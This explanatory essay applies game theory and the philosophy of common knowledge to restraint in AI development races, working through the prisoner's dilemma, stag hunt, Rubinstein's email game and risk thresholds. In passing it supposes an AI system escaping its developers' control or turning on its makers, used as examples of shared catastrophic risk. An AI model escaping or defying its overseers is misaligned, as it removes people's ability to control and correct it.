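# Common knowledge and common values as a basis for collective restraint in dangerous technology races

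## What is a dangerous technology race, and what would make rivals hold back?

In a dangerous technology race, each side gains by being first with a technology, but going faster raises the danger to everyone, including the winner. The rivals can be states, as they were with nuclear weapons, or companies. Restraint means choosing to slow or stop work on a technology, or not to build or use it, when one could. People have long hoped that rivals will restrain themselves once the danger is common knowledge, meaning roughly that each knows of it, knows that the others know, and so on without end. A related hope is that if rivals share enough values, losing to one another will matter less to them.

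Anthropic and OpenAI, two American companies at the front of AI development, face such a choice now. In *When AI builds itself*, published in mid-2026, Anthropic warned that recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor, might raise the risk of humans losing control of AI. That September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to improve its models more slowly. The four biggest AI companies, including OpenAI, all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours one Saturday, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down alone without some assurance that the other will not take advantage, as Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, observed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling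 for Restraint* (2026). Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, which gave them a strong reason to keep going.

### Four games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can describe this situation. In a simple model, each company either races or holds back, so there are four possible outcomes. Each company gives every outcome a payoff, which is a number for how good that outcome is by its own standards, counting money, safety, pride and anything else it cares about. In this grid, the first number in each cell is Anthropic's payoff and the second is OpenAI's. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

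| | OpenAI holds back | OpenAI races |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Anthropic races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If OpenAI holds back, Anthropic gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If OpenAI races, Anthropic gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore Anthropic's dominant choice, meaning that it gives the better result whatever OpenAI does, and the same is true for OpenAI. So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no side gains by changing only its own choice. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either company could move from 3 to 4 by racing.

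Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) retells the story behind the name. Two suspects would get light sentences if both kept quiet, but a suspect who informs on a silent partner goes free while the partner gets a very heavy sentence. Each informs, and both get moderate sentences.

If both companies come to believe that whoever races ahead alone has a fair chance of losing control of what it builds, the payoff for racing alone drops from 4 to 2. If OpenAI holds back, Anthropic now does better by holding back too, 3 against 2. If OpenAI races, Anthropic still does better by racing, 1 against 0. Neither choice is dominant any longer, and mutual restraint and a mutual race are both equilibria.

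This game is called the stag hunt, after a parable by Rousseau that *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) applied to relations between states. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but will chase a rabbit if he expects someone else to. With the numbers above, a company does best to hold back only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

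A real danger would probably lower more than one payoff. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled two countries, such as the United States and China, racing to build AI that can substitute for human thinking on most tasks of economic or military importance. In their model, both countries suffer the same harm whenever either one accelerates. A shared harm of 2 would lower every payoff in the original grid where somebody races, so that racing alone earns 2, a mutual race earns −1 each, and holding back against a racing rival earns −2. The game is still a stag hunt, because racing alone earns less than holding back together. Abraham and colleagues find the same split. Their game is a prisoner's dilemma when the expected gain from trying to be first exceeds the shared harm, and a coordination game, their name for the stag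 hunt, when the harm is larger.

In two other games, neither side needs to predict what its rival will do. In harmony, restraint is best whatever the rival does, so the sides need no agreement. In deadlock, racing is best whatever the rival does, and both sides prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint, so neither would want an agreement to hold back.

| Game | Both hold back | A holds back, B races | A races, B holds back | Both race | Equilibrium |
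|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | Both race |
| Stag hunt | 3, 3 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | Both hold back, or both race |
| Harmony | 3, 3 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | Both hold back |
| Deadlock | 1, 1 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 3, 3 | Both race |

More fear does not always lead to more restraint. If only the payoff for a mutual race in the prisoner's dilemma falls, from 1 to −1, each side would rather lose than have both sides race. The game then becomes chicken, in which, as Oye notes, a driver who expects the other to swerve has every temptation to drive straight on.

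### Which game are the rivals playing?

Martin's article for the Council on Foreign Relations likens the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, but a company that only wants assurance about its rival could just as well be in a stag hunt. The companies' offers don't show which game they are in. Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. That looks like the preference of a player in a stag hunt, who will hold back if others do, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma would make the same offer. Jervis points out that each side in a prisoner's dilemma would gladly give up its own power to defect if the others gave up theirs, and verification is one way to do that.

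A better test is whether a company would hold back if it were sure that its rival was holding back and could not see what the company was doing. Anthropic called the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead. So the same two companies may be in a prisoner's dilemma while secret work is possible, and in something much closer to a stag hunt once it is not.

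The game also depends on how much restraint is proposed. Amodei asked for pacing, which means developing no faster than safety work allows, rather than halting. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable, a less favourable view than his company's earlier talk of a verified pause. One of his reasons was that authoritarian states must not build AI first, a concern that would lose its force if every rival really stopped. Another was the technology's great benefits, which would be lost even if everyone honoured the stop. For somebody who gives those benefits enough weight, a full stop is a deadlock, while a slower pace may still be a stag hunt.

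In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked all AI companies to pause training runs for six months, and none did. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, attributes this to a lack of assurance, since no company could be confident that the others would follow. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense at the time because the models of 2023 were too weak for anyone to learn much about the risks from them, so the companies could have done little with the extra time. If he is right, they had little to gain from mutual restraint even with perfect trust, and the case is closer to deadlock than to a failed stag hunt.

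Oye passes on advice from the political scientist Harrison Wagner that applies to technology races. Observers who see conflict should suspect deadlock before asking why the parties missed a common interest, and those who see cooperation should suspect harmony before asking how the parties overcame temptation. In *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, Wagner (1983) also argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of conflict between states.

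Governments do sometimes rank outcomes in this way, though not always completely. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo by W. G. Nicholson about a railway contest with Russia near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson wrote that Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built a railway, and would be much worse off if Russia alone built one. If both built, the railways would cancel each other out at considerable expense. He favoured building, but never mentioned the fourth outcome, in which neither country built.

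### The claim, step by step

The idea that a commonly known danger makes rivals hold back packs several steps into one:

1. The danger is real.
2. Each side believes that it is.
3. Each side knows that the other believes it.
4. Given those beliefs, the payoffs favour mutual restraint, as in a stag hunt.
5. Each side trusts the other to act on that.
6. Both hold back.

Restraint depends on rivals believing the technology is dangerous, so a false alarm could also produce it. Whether the danger is real determines whether restraint is worth what rivals give up, and probably how long their belief survives new evidence.

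Knowledge affects a race in two ways. A side's beliefs about the danger change its own payoffs, even if it doesn't know what the rival thinks. Learning that the rival is also worried gives it a reason to expect the rival to hold back. But that expectation won't lead a side to hold back unless its beliefs about the danger have made restraint worthwhile. Two companies in a prisoner's dilemma can understand the danger, know that they both understand it, and still race because the prize outweighs the risk. Abraham and colleagues likewise argue that if the United States and China both judge that the benefits of being first exceed the risks, this shared judgement locks them into acceleration. They see an opening for cooperation only if both judge that the risks exceed the benefits and the two countries can exchange information and verify each other's commitments.

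Trust can also fail even when every earlier step is in place. All the hunters in the parable want the stag. But Jervis observes that one of them may doubt that another understands the situation or can control himself when a rabbit runs past, and that voicing this doubt makes the others more likely to defect.

Shared values can affect both the payoffs and the trust between rivals. Jervis argues that being exploited harms a state less when it and its rival have compatible ideologies or a common culture. In the grid, this raises the 0 that a side gets for holding back while its rival races. The American debate over the hydrogen bomb centred on the size of that payoff, though the disagreement was about military strength rather than values. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country safe enough to survive a Soviet lead, while its advocates thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe all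 but certain. Raising that payoff alone does not remove the incentive to race in a prisoner's dilemma, because a side still gets 4 for racing while its rival holds back, compared with 3 if both hold back. To remove that incentive, values must also make winning alone less attractive. Oye allows for this, writing that states may internalise norms and so come to value the outcomes differently.

A government that knows its rival finds a weapon abhorrent has grounds to trust the rival to hold back, beyond any calculation about danger. Those grounds may not last, because leaders cannot bind their successors, and Jervis lists shifting values among the reasons a state that is content today may not be content later.

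### Restraint for other reasons

Rivals sometimes hold back for reasons other than common knowledge and common values, so a historical case supports the claim only if the other explanations fail. One such explanation is the threat of punishment by a stronger power. For companies, that power is the government. Felstead regards a statute requiring AI developers to stop at certain thresholds as the cleanest solution, and a company might obey it out of fear of the law, whatever it thought of the danger or its competitors. But he warns that US antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to limit output, might prohibit a voluntary joint pause. States have no government above them, so the threat would have to come from another state or a coalition strong enough to coerce them.

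The other reason a state might not build a weapon is that it lacks the means or the interest. A state that cannot build the weapon has no choice to make, so it is not exercising restraint. If it could build the weapon but sees no use for it, its interests are already in harmony with its rivals', and we learn little from its abstention about how rivals resist temptation.

Restraint based on fear of a rival's retaliation is harder to classify. When the same parties meet repeatedly, each can respond to the other's racing by racing too. Oye explains how that prospect can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided each side can detect what the other does. Abraham and colleagues add that with AI, the technology's arrival ends the game and leaves no later round in which to punish. This kind of restraint depends on a threat between equals, but it overlaps with restraint from shared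 danger when the retaliation would itself be the catastrophe both sides fear, as with nuclear war.

In each case, it helps to ask whether the side could have built or used the technology, whether it saw an advantage in doing so, and who would have punished it. The question about advantage needs care because an army may report no interest in a weapon either because the weapon works badly or because its officers think it barbarous. Only the officers' objection is evidence for the power of common values, and only if the enemy shares it.

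## What does it mean for a danger to be common knowledge?

Two companies can both know that a technology is dangerous without either knowing what the other knows. *Common Knowledge* (Lederman, 2017), a survey of the philosophy of the subject, includes a classroom game from the philosopher Daniel Greco in which that gap matters a great deal. A professor asks each student to write down the name of a US state without talking to the others. If everyone writes the same name, and it isn't the state they are in, each student wins $10.

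Suppose the professor grew up in Maine. If she tells only one student, that student has private knowledge, which doesn't help in this game. If she whispers it to each student and says she is telling nobody else, the class has mutual knowledge. Everyone knows about Maine, but no one has a reason to expect the others to write it down. If she announces it to the whole class, it becomes common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end, which makes "Maine" the obvious answer.

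In an intermediate case, the professor whispers to each student that she is telling everyone about Maine, but that each of the other students thinks they are the only one who knows. Everyone then knows that everyone knows, but a student still has little reason to expect "Maine" from the others. Longer whispers can add one layer of knowledge at a time, but it seems they never have the same effect as the announcement. Lederman is less sure about the longest whispers, because hardly anyone can follow them. In experiments, people did no better than chance at remembering reports with six nested layers of who thinks what.

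### The definitions of Lewis and Aumann

Nobody can think infinitely many thoughts, so it may seem that nobody could have common knowledge. David Lewis, the philosopher who coined the term in *Convention* (1969), held that people need only a suitable event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) sets out his account. An event such as the professor's announcement makes a fact common knowledge in a group if:

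- everyone has reason to believe that the event happened;
- the event gives everyone reason to believe that everyone has reason to believe it happened;
- the event gives everyone reason to believe the fact.

The members must also share standards of reasoning and background information, and know that they do. Each student can then work out that the others will conclude what she concludes, that they can work out the same about her, and so on indefinitely. She doesn't have to reason through each layer, since the announcement implies all of them.

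Rivals may lack those shared standards. If an AI system escaped its developers' control in full view of the world, the escape would be common knowledge, but the danger of the technology would not be if each company suspected that its rivals blamed the escape on one developer's carelessness. Lewis's account also concerns reasons for belief, so a group can have common knowledge, in his sense, of something false. He later called the word "knowledge" unfortunate for this reason.

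The standard mathematical definition comes from Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). It starts from a list of possible states of the world. Each person's information rules out some of these states, and a person knows a fact if it is true in every state that remains.

For example, suppose company A tests a new training method. If the method proves dangerous, A sends company B a warning and B sends back a confirmation. Either message may fail to arrive.

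| State | Is the method dangerous? | What happens | A confuses it with | B confuses it with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A sends nothing | None | State 2 |
| 2 | Yes | The warning goes astray | State 3 | State 1 |
| 3 | Yes | The warning arrives, the confirmation goes astray | State 2 | State 4 |
| 4 | Yes | Both messages arrive | None | State 3 |

In state 4, both companies know of the danger, and A knows that B knows. But B cannot rule out state 3. In state 3, A could not rule out state 2, and in state 2, B could not rule out state 1, where there is no danger. Under Aumann's definition, a fact is common knowledge only if it is true in every state that such a chain can reach. In symbols, M ⊆ E, where M is the set of reachable states and E is the set of states where the fact is true. Here the chain reaches state 1, so the danger is not common knowledge. If the companies had watched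 the test together, both could tell dangerous states from safe ones, so no chain from a dangerous state could reach a safe one.

### Public statements and hidden views

A public announcement can change what people do even when it tells them something they all already knew. The usual demonstration is the muddy children puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells with diners at a barbecue. Suppose two diners, Ann and Ben, have sauce on their faces, and nobody can see their own face. The cook announces that at least one diner is messy, which everyone already knew because everyone could see at least one messy face. He says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy diners have wiped their faces. Nobody moves at the first ring. At the second, Ann and Ben both reach for napkins.

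Before the announcement, Ann thinks her own face might be clean, in which case Ben would see no sauce and would not know that anyone was messy. After the announcement, if Ben saw no sauce, he would realise that he was the messy one and wipe his face at the first ring. When he doesn't, Ann knows that he saw sauce on her, and Ben reasons the same way about Ann. With three messy diners, everyone already knows that everyone knows somebody is messy. The announcement adds a third "everyone knows that", and all three wipe their faces at the third ring.

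The social scientist Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies help people coordinate because everyone present can see that everyone else is watching. He also built a mathematical model of people who will join a revolt only if enough others do, and it fits companies considering a pause. For example, four companies might each be willing to pause if at least three of the four do. They are arranged in a square, and each has told its two neighbours that it is willing but has no contact with the company opposite. Every company therefore knows of three willing companies, counting itself, which is enough for a pause.

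No company pauses, because none can count on enough of the others. Company 1 knows that companies 2 and 4 are willing, but for all it knows company 3 is not. If company 3 were unwilling, company 2 would know of only one willing partner and would not take the risk. So company 1 cannot count on company 2 or, by the same reasoning, on company 4. If three of the companies all talked to one another, their willingness would be common knowledge among them and they could pause together. A round of two-way conversations may therefore achieve less than a single meeting of three. Even a meeting does not guarantee a pause, since no company would pause if it expected the others not to, and carrying on is therefore still an equilibrium. Chwe's model assumes that people settle on the equilibrium in which most of them take part.

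People who hide their views keep those views from becoming common knowledge. In an example by the philosopher Jane Heal, which Lederman quotes, a diner drops a piece of potato and tries to retrieve it unnoticed. Her companion sees but tactfully pretends not to. Both know about the potato, but it is not out in the open between them. The economist Timur Kuran studied concealment across whole societies in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He used the term "preference falsification" for misstating what one wants because of social pressure. A majority can then look like a minority even to its own members, who each stay quiet for fear of standing alone.

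An engineer who fears losing a job, or a company that fears for its share price, has a motive to play down a danger. A company that would gain if its rivals slowed down has a motive to exaggerate it. Since everyone in the industry knows about both motives, a public warning may show only that someone issued it, not that the danger is real. Sceptics made this point about the 2023 statement on extinction risk that the heads of leading AI companies signed.

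### What rivals need to know about each other

Besides the danger itself, a side deciding whether to hold back in a race would like to know that its rival believes in the danger, prefers mutual restraint even to racing alone, and is holding back. Common knowledge of the danger does not establish the rival's preference or conduct, and whether it establishes the rival's belief depends on the definition. On Aumann's definition it does, because a fact cannot be common knowledge unless everyone knows it. On Lewis's definition it establishes only that the rival has reason to believe in the danger, and a government may have all the evidence and still not take the danger seriously.

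Neither definition covers the rival's preferences, and in a prisoner's dilemma those lead both sides to race however well they know each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts David Hume's 1740 example of two farmers in this position. Their corn ripens at different times, and each needs the other's help with the harvest. The farmer whose corn ripens later understands her neighbour's preferences well enough to foresee that, once she has helped him, he will have nothing to gain from returning the favour. So she doesn't help him, he doesn't help her, and both lose much of their crop.

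Preferences are also harder to make public than rules. Gonczarowski and Moses (2024), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, quote the economist Robert Wilson, who thought it reasonable to treat the rules of trading as common knowledge, but not one trader's estimate of another's preferences or information. The text of a treaty can likewise be common knowledge, but what a signatory would do if nobody were looking is harder to make common knowledge.

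The four biggest AI companies publicly endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, so it could become common knowledge that all four had asked for restraint. But none of them could tell from an endorsement whether another company had slowed down. They would need separate evidence for that.

### The electronic mail game

Suppose two sides want mutual restraint, and each will hold back if it is confident enough that the other will. Computer scientists and economists have found that even then, talking can fail to bring about restraint.

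Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, describes the problem of coordinated attack. Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. If both attack, they win, but a general who attacks alone suffers a catastrophe, much like a side that holds back while its rival races. They can communicate only by sending a messenger through the enemy camp. When the northern general sends word that he will attack, he cannot be sure that the messenger got through. The southern general receives the message and, knowing about that doubt, sends a confirmation, but he cannot be sure that it arrived. Each message that gets through adds a layer of knowledge, but no number of messages produces common knowledge. If the generals have a common belief that neither will attack unless he believes the other will, they never attack.

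Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, turned the story into a game with probabilities and payoffs. Lederman works through a variant that can be restated as a race between two companies. A fair coin decides whether a technology is safe or dangerous. A company that races always gets 0. If the technology is safe, a company that holds back loses 2, whatever its rival does. If it is dangerous, each company gets 1 if both hold back, but a company that holds back alone loses 2. Holding back from a dangerous technology is therefore worthwhile only if the rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same, since 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2) = 0, the payoff from racing. This minimum probability is the required trust.

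Only company A learns how the coin landed. If the technology is dangerous, A's computer automatically sends B a warning. B's computer confirms the warning, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a one in ten chance of being lost. Each company then sees only how many messages its own computer sent.

| What the company sees | What may have happened | The most it can expect from holding back |
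|---|---|---|
| A sent nothing | The technology is safe | −2 |
| B sent nothing | The technology is safe (10/11), or the warning went astray (1/11) | −19/11, about −1.7 |
| A sent one message | The warning went astray (10/19), or B's confirmation did (9/19) | −11/19, about −0.6 |
| B sent one message | B's confirmation went astray (10/19), or A's answer to it did (9/19) | −11/19, about −0.6 |

If A sent nothing, it knows that the technology is safe, and it races. If B sent nothing, the technology is probably safe, so B races too. If A sent one message, it knows that the danger is real, but the warning may have gone astray, in which case B sent nothing and will race. Even if A were certain that B would hold back if the warning arrived, A's expected payoff from holding back would be 10/19 × (−2) + 9/19 × 1 = −11/19, so A races. The same reasoning applies to B when it has sent one message, then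 to A when it has sent two, and so on, so both companies race however many messages they send.

A more reliable network would not help. When the exchange stops, a company cannot tell whether its own last message was lost or the answer to it was. Its own message is always more likely to have been lost, because an answer can be lost only if the message arrived first. The chance that the rival received the message is therefore always below one half, but a company needs to be two-thirds sure of its rival's restraint before it will hold back. If only one message in a million were lost, the computers would exchange about a million messages on average in a dangerous world, and both companies would still race. *Faulty Communication*, a later paper on variations of the game, finds that restraint still fails with more realistic timing, and in larger groups whose members meet in public but never all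 at once.

### Cooperation without common knowledge

Rubinstein found this result hard to accept, and people who play similar games in laboratories often do cooperate after a few messages. The simplest way to avoid it is to switch off the confirmations, so that the companies learn less about each other but do better. Suppose A sends a single warning that B cannot answer. A can then hold back whenever the technology is dangerous, and B can hold back whenever it receives a warning. A's expected payoff is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7, which is better than racing. Once B has the warning, it can count on A to hold back, so its expected payoff is 1.

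The economists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a weaker form of common knowledge, common p-belief, that explains the difference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, a group has common p-belief in a fact if everyone believes it with a probability of at least p, everyone believes with a probability of at least p that everyone does so, and so on. When the single warning arrives, the danger becomes common 0.9-belief, which exceeds the required trust of two-thirds. A is 90 per cent sure that the warning arrived, B is certain of it, and each can work this out about the other. With automatic confirmations, each new message only moves the doubt to whether the next one arrived, so the danger never becomes common p-belief at the two-thirds level, however many messages arrive.

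A mediator can help in the same way. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds one who informs both players separately, and finds that they can cooperate on mutual knowledge alone if messages are rarely lost. With the payoffs above, and messages that fail independently one time in ten, a company that hears from the mediator is 90 per cent sure that its rival has heard too. In a real race, an inspectorate that reported to both sides could play this role. Rubinstein also noticed that a fixed limit on the number of messages makes cooperation possible again, and Lederman points out that ordinary communication always has such a limit.

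Lederman explains the paradox as the result of assuming too much about what the players know of each other. The argument for racing works only if each company is certain that its rival will choose whatever serves it best, certain that the rival is certain of this, and so on. *Two Paradoxes* relaxes this assumption by adding a type of player who cooperates more readily than the odds justify. Suppose B has sent one message and thinks it 60 per cent likely that A is of this type. Then B should put the chance that A will hold back at 15/19, or about 79 per cent. This gives B an expected payoff of 7/19 from holding back, which is better than racing. B's willingness to hold back can in turn persuade a strictly calculating A to do the same, once A has sent two messages.

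This has a hopeful implication for common values, although Lederman doesn't draw it. If a company might hold back on principle, its rival has a self-interested reason to hold back too. But if a company might race out of sheer ambition, its rival presumably has a reason to race.

More layers of knowledge can also do harm. In the centipede game, another of the encyclopedia's examples, two players take turns choosing whether to continue the game or end it. If each could trust the other to continue, both would expect a payoff of 3. But the last player would do better to stop, so the player before should stop first. The same reasoning applies to every earlier move, so the first player ends the game immediately and each gets 1. A slowdown that rivals arrange in stages, with a known final stage, could unravel in the same way. Rivals less sure of each other's reasoning might keep it going longer.

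### Is common knowledge possible at all?

Some philosophers doubt that anyone ever has common knowledge in the strict sense. If a group has common knowledge of something, every member must know that the group has it. The slightest doubt about whether a rival heard a warning, understood it or believed it therefore destroys common knowledge, and real rivals always have some doubt. Common p-belief is compatible with doubt of up to 1 − p.

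People may lack common knowledge even of something they can all plainly see. In another argument of Lederman's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, Alice and Bob are looking at a toy sailboat with a mast 300 centimetres tall. Because eyesight is imprecise, they may lack common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 centimetres, even though it seems obvious that they have it. For all Alice knows, the mast looks 299 centimetres tall to Bob. If it did, then for all he knew it would look 298 centimetres tall to her, and about two hundred such steps lead down to 100. The philosopher Daniel Immerman replied that the chain breaks if there are heights that nobody would consider, for instance because Alice and Bob both know that somebody has stolen all the masts between 100 and 300 centimetres. Technological dangers probably differ in whether they have such gaps. The explosion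 of an atomic bomb leaves little room for intermediate readings, whereas a risk estimate from AI safety tests can vary gradually from alarming to tolerable.

Uncertain delays can also prevent common knowledge, even when every message arrives. Gonczarowski and Moses give the example of a message that takes either one or two seconds, sent at a time the receiver doesn't know. Two seconds after sending it, the sender knows that it has arrived. But the receiver may have only just received it, and so can't rule out that it was sent one second ago, in which case the sender would not yet know that it had arrived. Each further second adds one more layer of knowledge about what the other knows, but common knowledge requires infinitely many layers. By this standard, two people who shake hands on a deal do not have common knowledge of it, because the time each brain takes to register the handshake is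 slightly uncertain.

Gonczarowski and Moses think the fault lies in the definition, which requires everyone to gain common knowledge at the same instant. They propose tying knowledge to events instead. It is enough that the sender knows, when sending the message, that the receiver will know what it says when it arrives, that the receiver then knows the sender knew this, and so on. A note that takes a pigeon seven or eight hours to deliver can become common knowledge in this sense, provided the pigeon is certain to arrive. The proposal does not help with the electronic mail game, where messages can get lost. An unreliable channel is therefore a much bigger problem than a slow one for rivals who want to coordinate.

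These doubts weaken the idea that restraint must wait for perfect common knowledge. Each side still needs enough confidence in the other, and how much it needs depends on what it stands to lose.

### When rivals openly disagree about the danger

The discussion so far has treated the danger as either real or not, but rivals usually argue about its size. Aumann devised his definition of common knowledge to prove a theorem about such disagreements. Suppose two people had the same prior probabilities before seeing their separate evidence. If their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those current probabilities must be equal.

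For example, two companies start out believing there is a 20 per cent chance that a training method is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 4. Company A runs a test that halves the odds to 1 to 8, or 11 per cent. Company B runs an independent test that triples the original odds to 3 to 4, or 43 per cent. When they announce these figures, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was, provided it knows the other's starting estimate and trusts it to have reasoned correctly. Together, the tests give odds of 3 to 8, so both companies should move to 27 per cent.

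The proof again uses the set M of all states that a chain of doubts can reach. M divides into groups of states that A cannot tell apart. If A's estimate is common knowledge, it must be the same in every group, so it equals the probability of danger across M. The same is true of B's estimate, so the two are equal.

Rivals in real races keep disagreeing in public, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must fail. They may have started with different priors, such as about how likely a very capable machine is to turn on its makers. They may not trust each other to weigh evidence properly. Or they may announce estimates they don't believe, in which case their real estimates are not common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can also keep disagreeing if each knows the other's estimate but the estimates are not common knowledge.

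The remedy depends on which condition has failed. If the companies have seen different evidence, they can share their test results. Sharing results will narrow a difference in priors only as far as the evidence is strong, and it will do little about a rival who is bluffing. A lasting disagreement is therefore a sign that another joint study may not be enough.

Rivals can hold back without agreeing on the probability of disaster. One company might put it at 10 per cent and the other at 40 per cent, but if both find the risk too high to race, each only needs to be confident that the other does too. Two companies that agree on 27 per cent could still choose differently if only one of them thinks the prize is worth the risk.

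## How great must a shared danger be before restraint is stable?

Whether a danger is great enough to stop a race depends on how much there is to gain by racing. Abraham and colleagues model this trade-off with two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each country chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one with less effort put into reducing risks. Exactly one country gets AGI first and earns A. The other earns a smaller amount, B, from using the technology later.

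If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, the shared harm. The value of c can be an average over possible outcomes. For example, c would be 3 if acceleration brought a 10 per cent chance of a disaster in which each country lost 30.

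Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3. If both countries hold back, each can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. A country that races alone can expect 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, minus the harm. Before subtracting the harm, racing alone gains the country 1.6. In general, this gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B), the increase in the country's chance of being first multiplied by the first-mover advantage.

| What the countries do | Payoff to a country | If the harm is 1 | If the harm is 3 |
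|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| It races alone | 7.6 − c | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| It holds back alone | 4.4 − c | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Both race | 6 − c | 5 | 3 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the harm is 1 and a stag hunt when it is 3. The dividing line is a harm of 1.6, where the harm equals the gain.

The harm discourages a country from racing only if its rival might hold back. If the rival is going to race, both countries suffer the harm whether or not the first country races, so racing is still better by 1.6. This is why *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that a greater catastrophe does not deter a race.

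### How much trust restraint requires

Even when the harm from racing exceeds the gain, a country needs some confidence that its rival will hold back. Let q be the probability that it does. Racing gains the country 1.6 whatever the rival does, but it causes extra harm, c, only if the rival holds back. The expected extra harm is therefore q × c, and holding back is better if this is more than 1.6. This means q must exceed the gain divided by the harm. If the harm is 3, the threshold is 1.6/3, or about 53 per cent.

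If the harm were only just above 1.6, a country would have to be almost certain that its rival would show restraint before doing so itself. If the harm were 16, it would need to be only 10 per cent confident. The required confidence never falls to zero, so a mutual race remains an equilibrium however great the harm.

More rivals make restraint harder. If one racer is enough to cause the whole harm, a side needs to be 53 per cent sure that all its rivals will hold back. Each of the four biggest AI companies has three rivals. If those rivals decided independently, a company would need to be about 81 per cent sure of each one, because 0.81 × 0.81 × 0.81 is about 0.53.

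Abraham and colleagues call for verification and common knowledge of the risks because, in every version of their model, a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will. If two countries put the harm at 3, restraint requires common p-belief of at least 53 per cent, which means that each must assign at least that probability to the danger and to the other's belief in it. Verification can help each country trust the other to act on that belief.

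However, the model assumes that both countries have the same information and see the risks alike. It therefore can't show whether open discussion would bring them to agree about the danger, or how they would behave if they disagreed.

### The threshold as a chance of disaster

People who argue about AI talk more often about the probability of disaster than about an average harm. A simpler model, in which each side either builds a technology or doesn't, gives the threshold as a probability. If nobody builds, each side gets 0. Whoever builds first gets W if the technology works safely. The technology causes a disaster with probability p, in which case both sides get D, a large negative number.

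A side that builds alone can expect (1 − p)W − p|D|, where p is the chance of disaster, W is the value of winning and |D| is the size of the disaster. Restraint is an equilibrium if this is negative, which requires p to be greater than W/(W + |D|). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. It would be 50 per cent if the two were equal in size, and 1 per cent if disaster were 99 times as bad.

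Crossing the threshold makes restraint only just possible. Suppose that winning is worth 1, disaster −9, and losing to a rival whose technology works safely −1. If both sides build, each is equally likely to be first, and the chance of disaster is the same as if only one had built. With a 20 per cent chance of disaster, a side that builds while its rival holds back loses 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1 on average. If the rival builds, joining in gains 0.8 on average, because in the 80 per cent of cases without a disaster it replaces a certain loss of 1 with an even chance of winning or losing 1. If q is the probability a side gives to its rival holding back, then holding back is better when q × 1 is more than (1 − q) × 0.8, which requires q to be more than about 44 per cent.

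| Chance of disaster | Required trust |
|---|---|
| 5% | No amount is enough |
| 10% | 100% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 50% | 11% |

How bad it is to lose doesn't affect the 10 per cent threshold, though it does affect the required trust above it.

These thresholds are close to the range in which experts disagree. In *Part III* of a series on AI chips that can prove how their owners use them, Aarne and Petrie (2025) cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers. The median researcher saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. At exactly 5 per cent, restraint is an equilibrium only for a side that considers disaster at least 19 times as bad as winning is good. Many people would say extinction is far worse than that, but a government or company might not weigh it so heavily.

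### How quickly a rival would notice

Whether an agreement to hold back is stable also depends on how far ahead a cheat could get before anyone noticed. Aarne and Petrie give each side a payoff of 1 for keeping the agreement, 1.5 for winning the race that follows if it breaks down, and 0 for losing the race or suffering a catastrophe. With a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, cheating is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × the cheat's chance of winning. This is less than the payoff for keeping the agreement as long as the cheat's chance of winning is below about 74 per cent.

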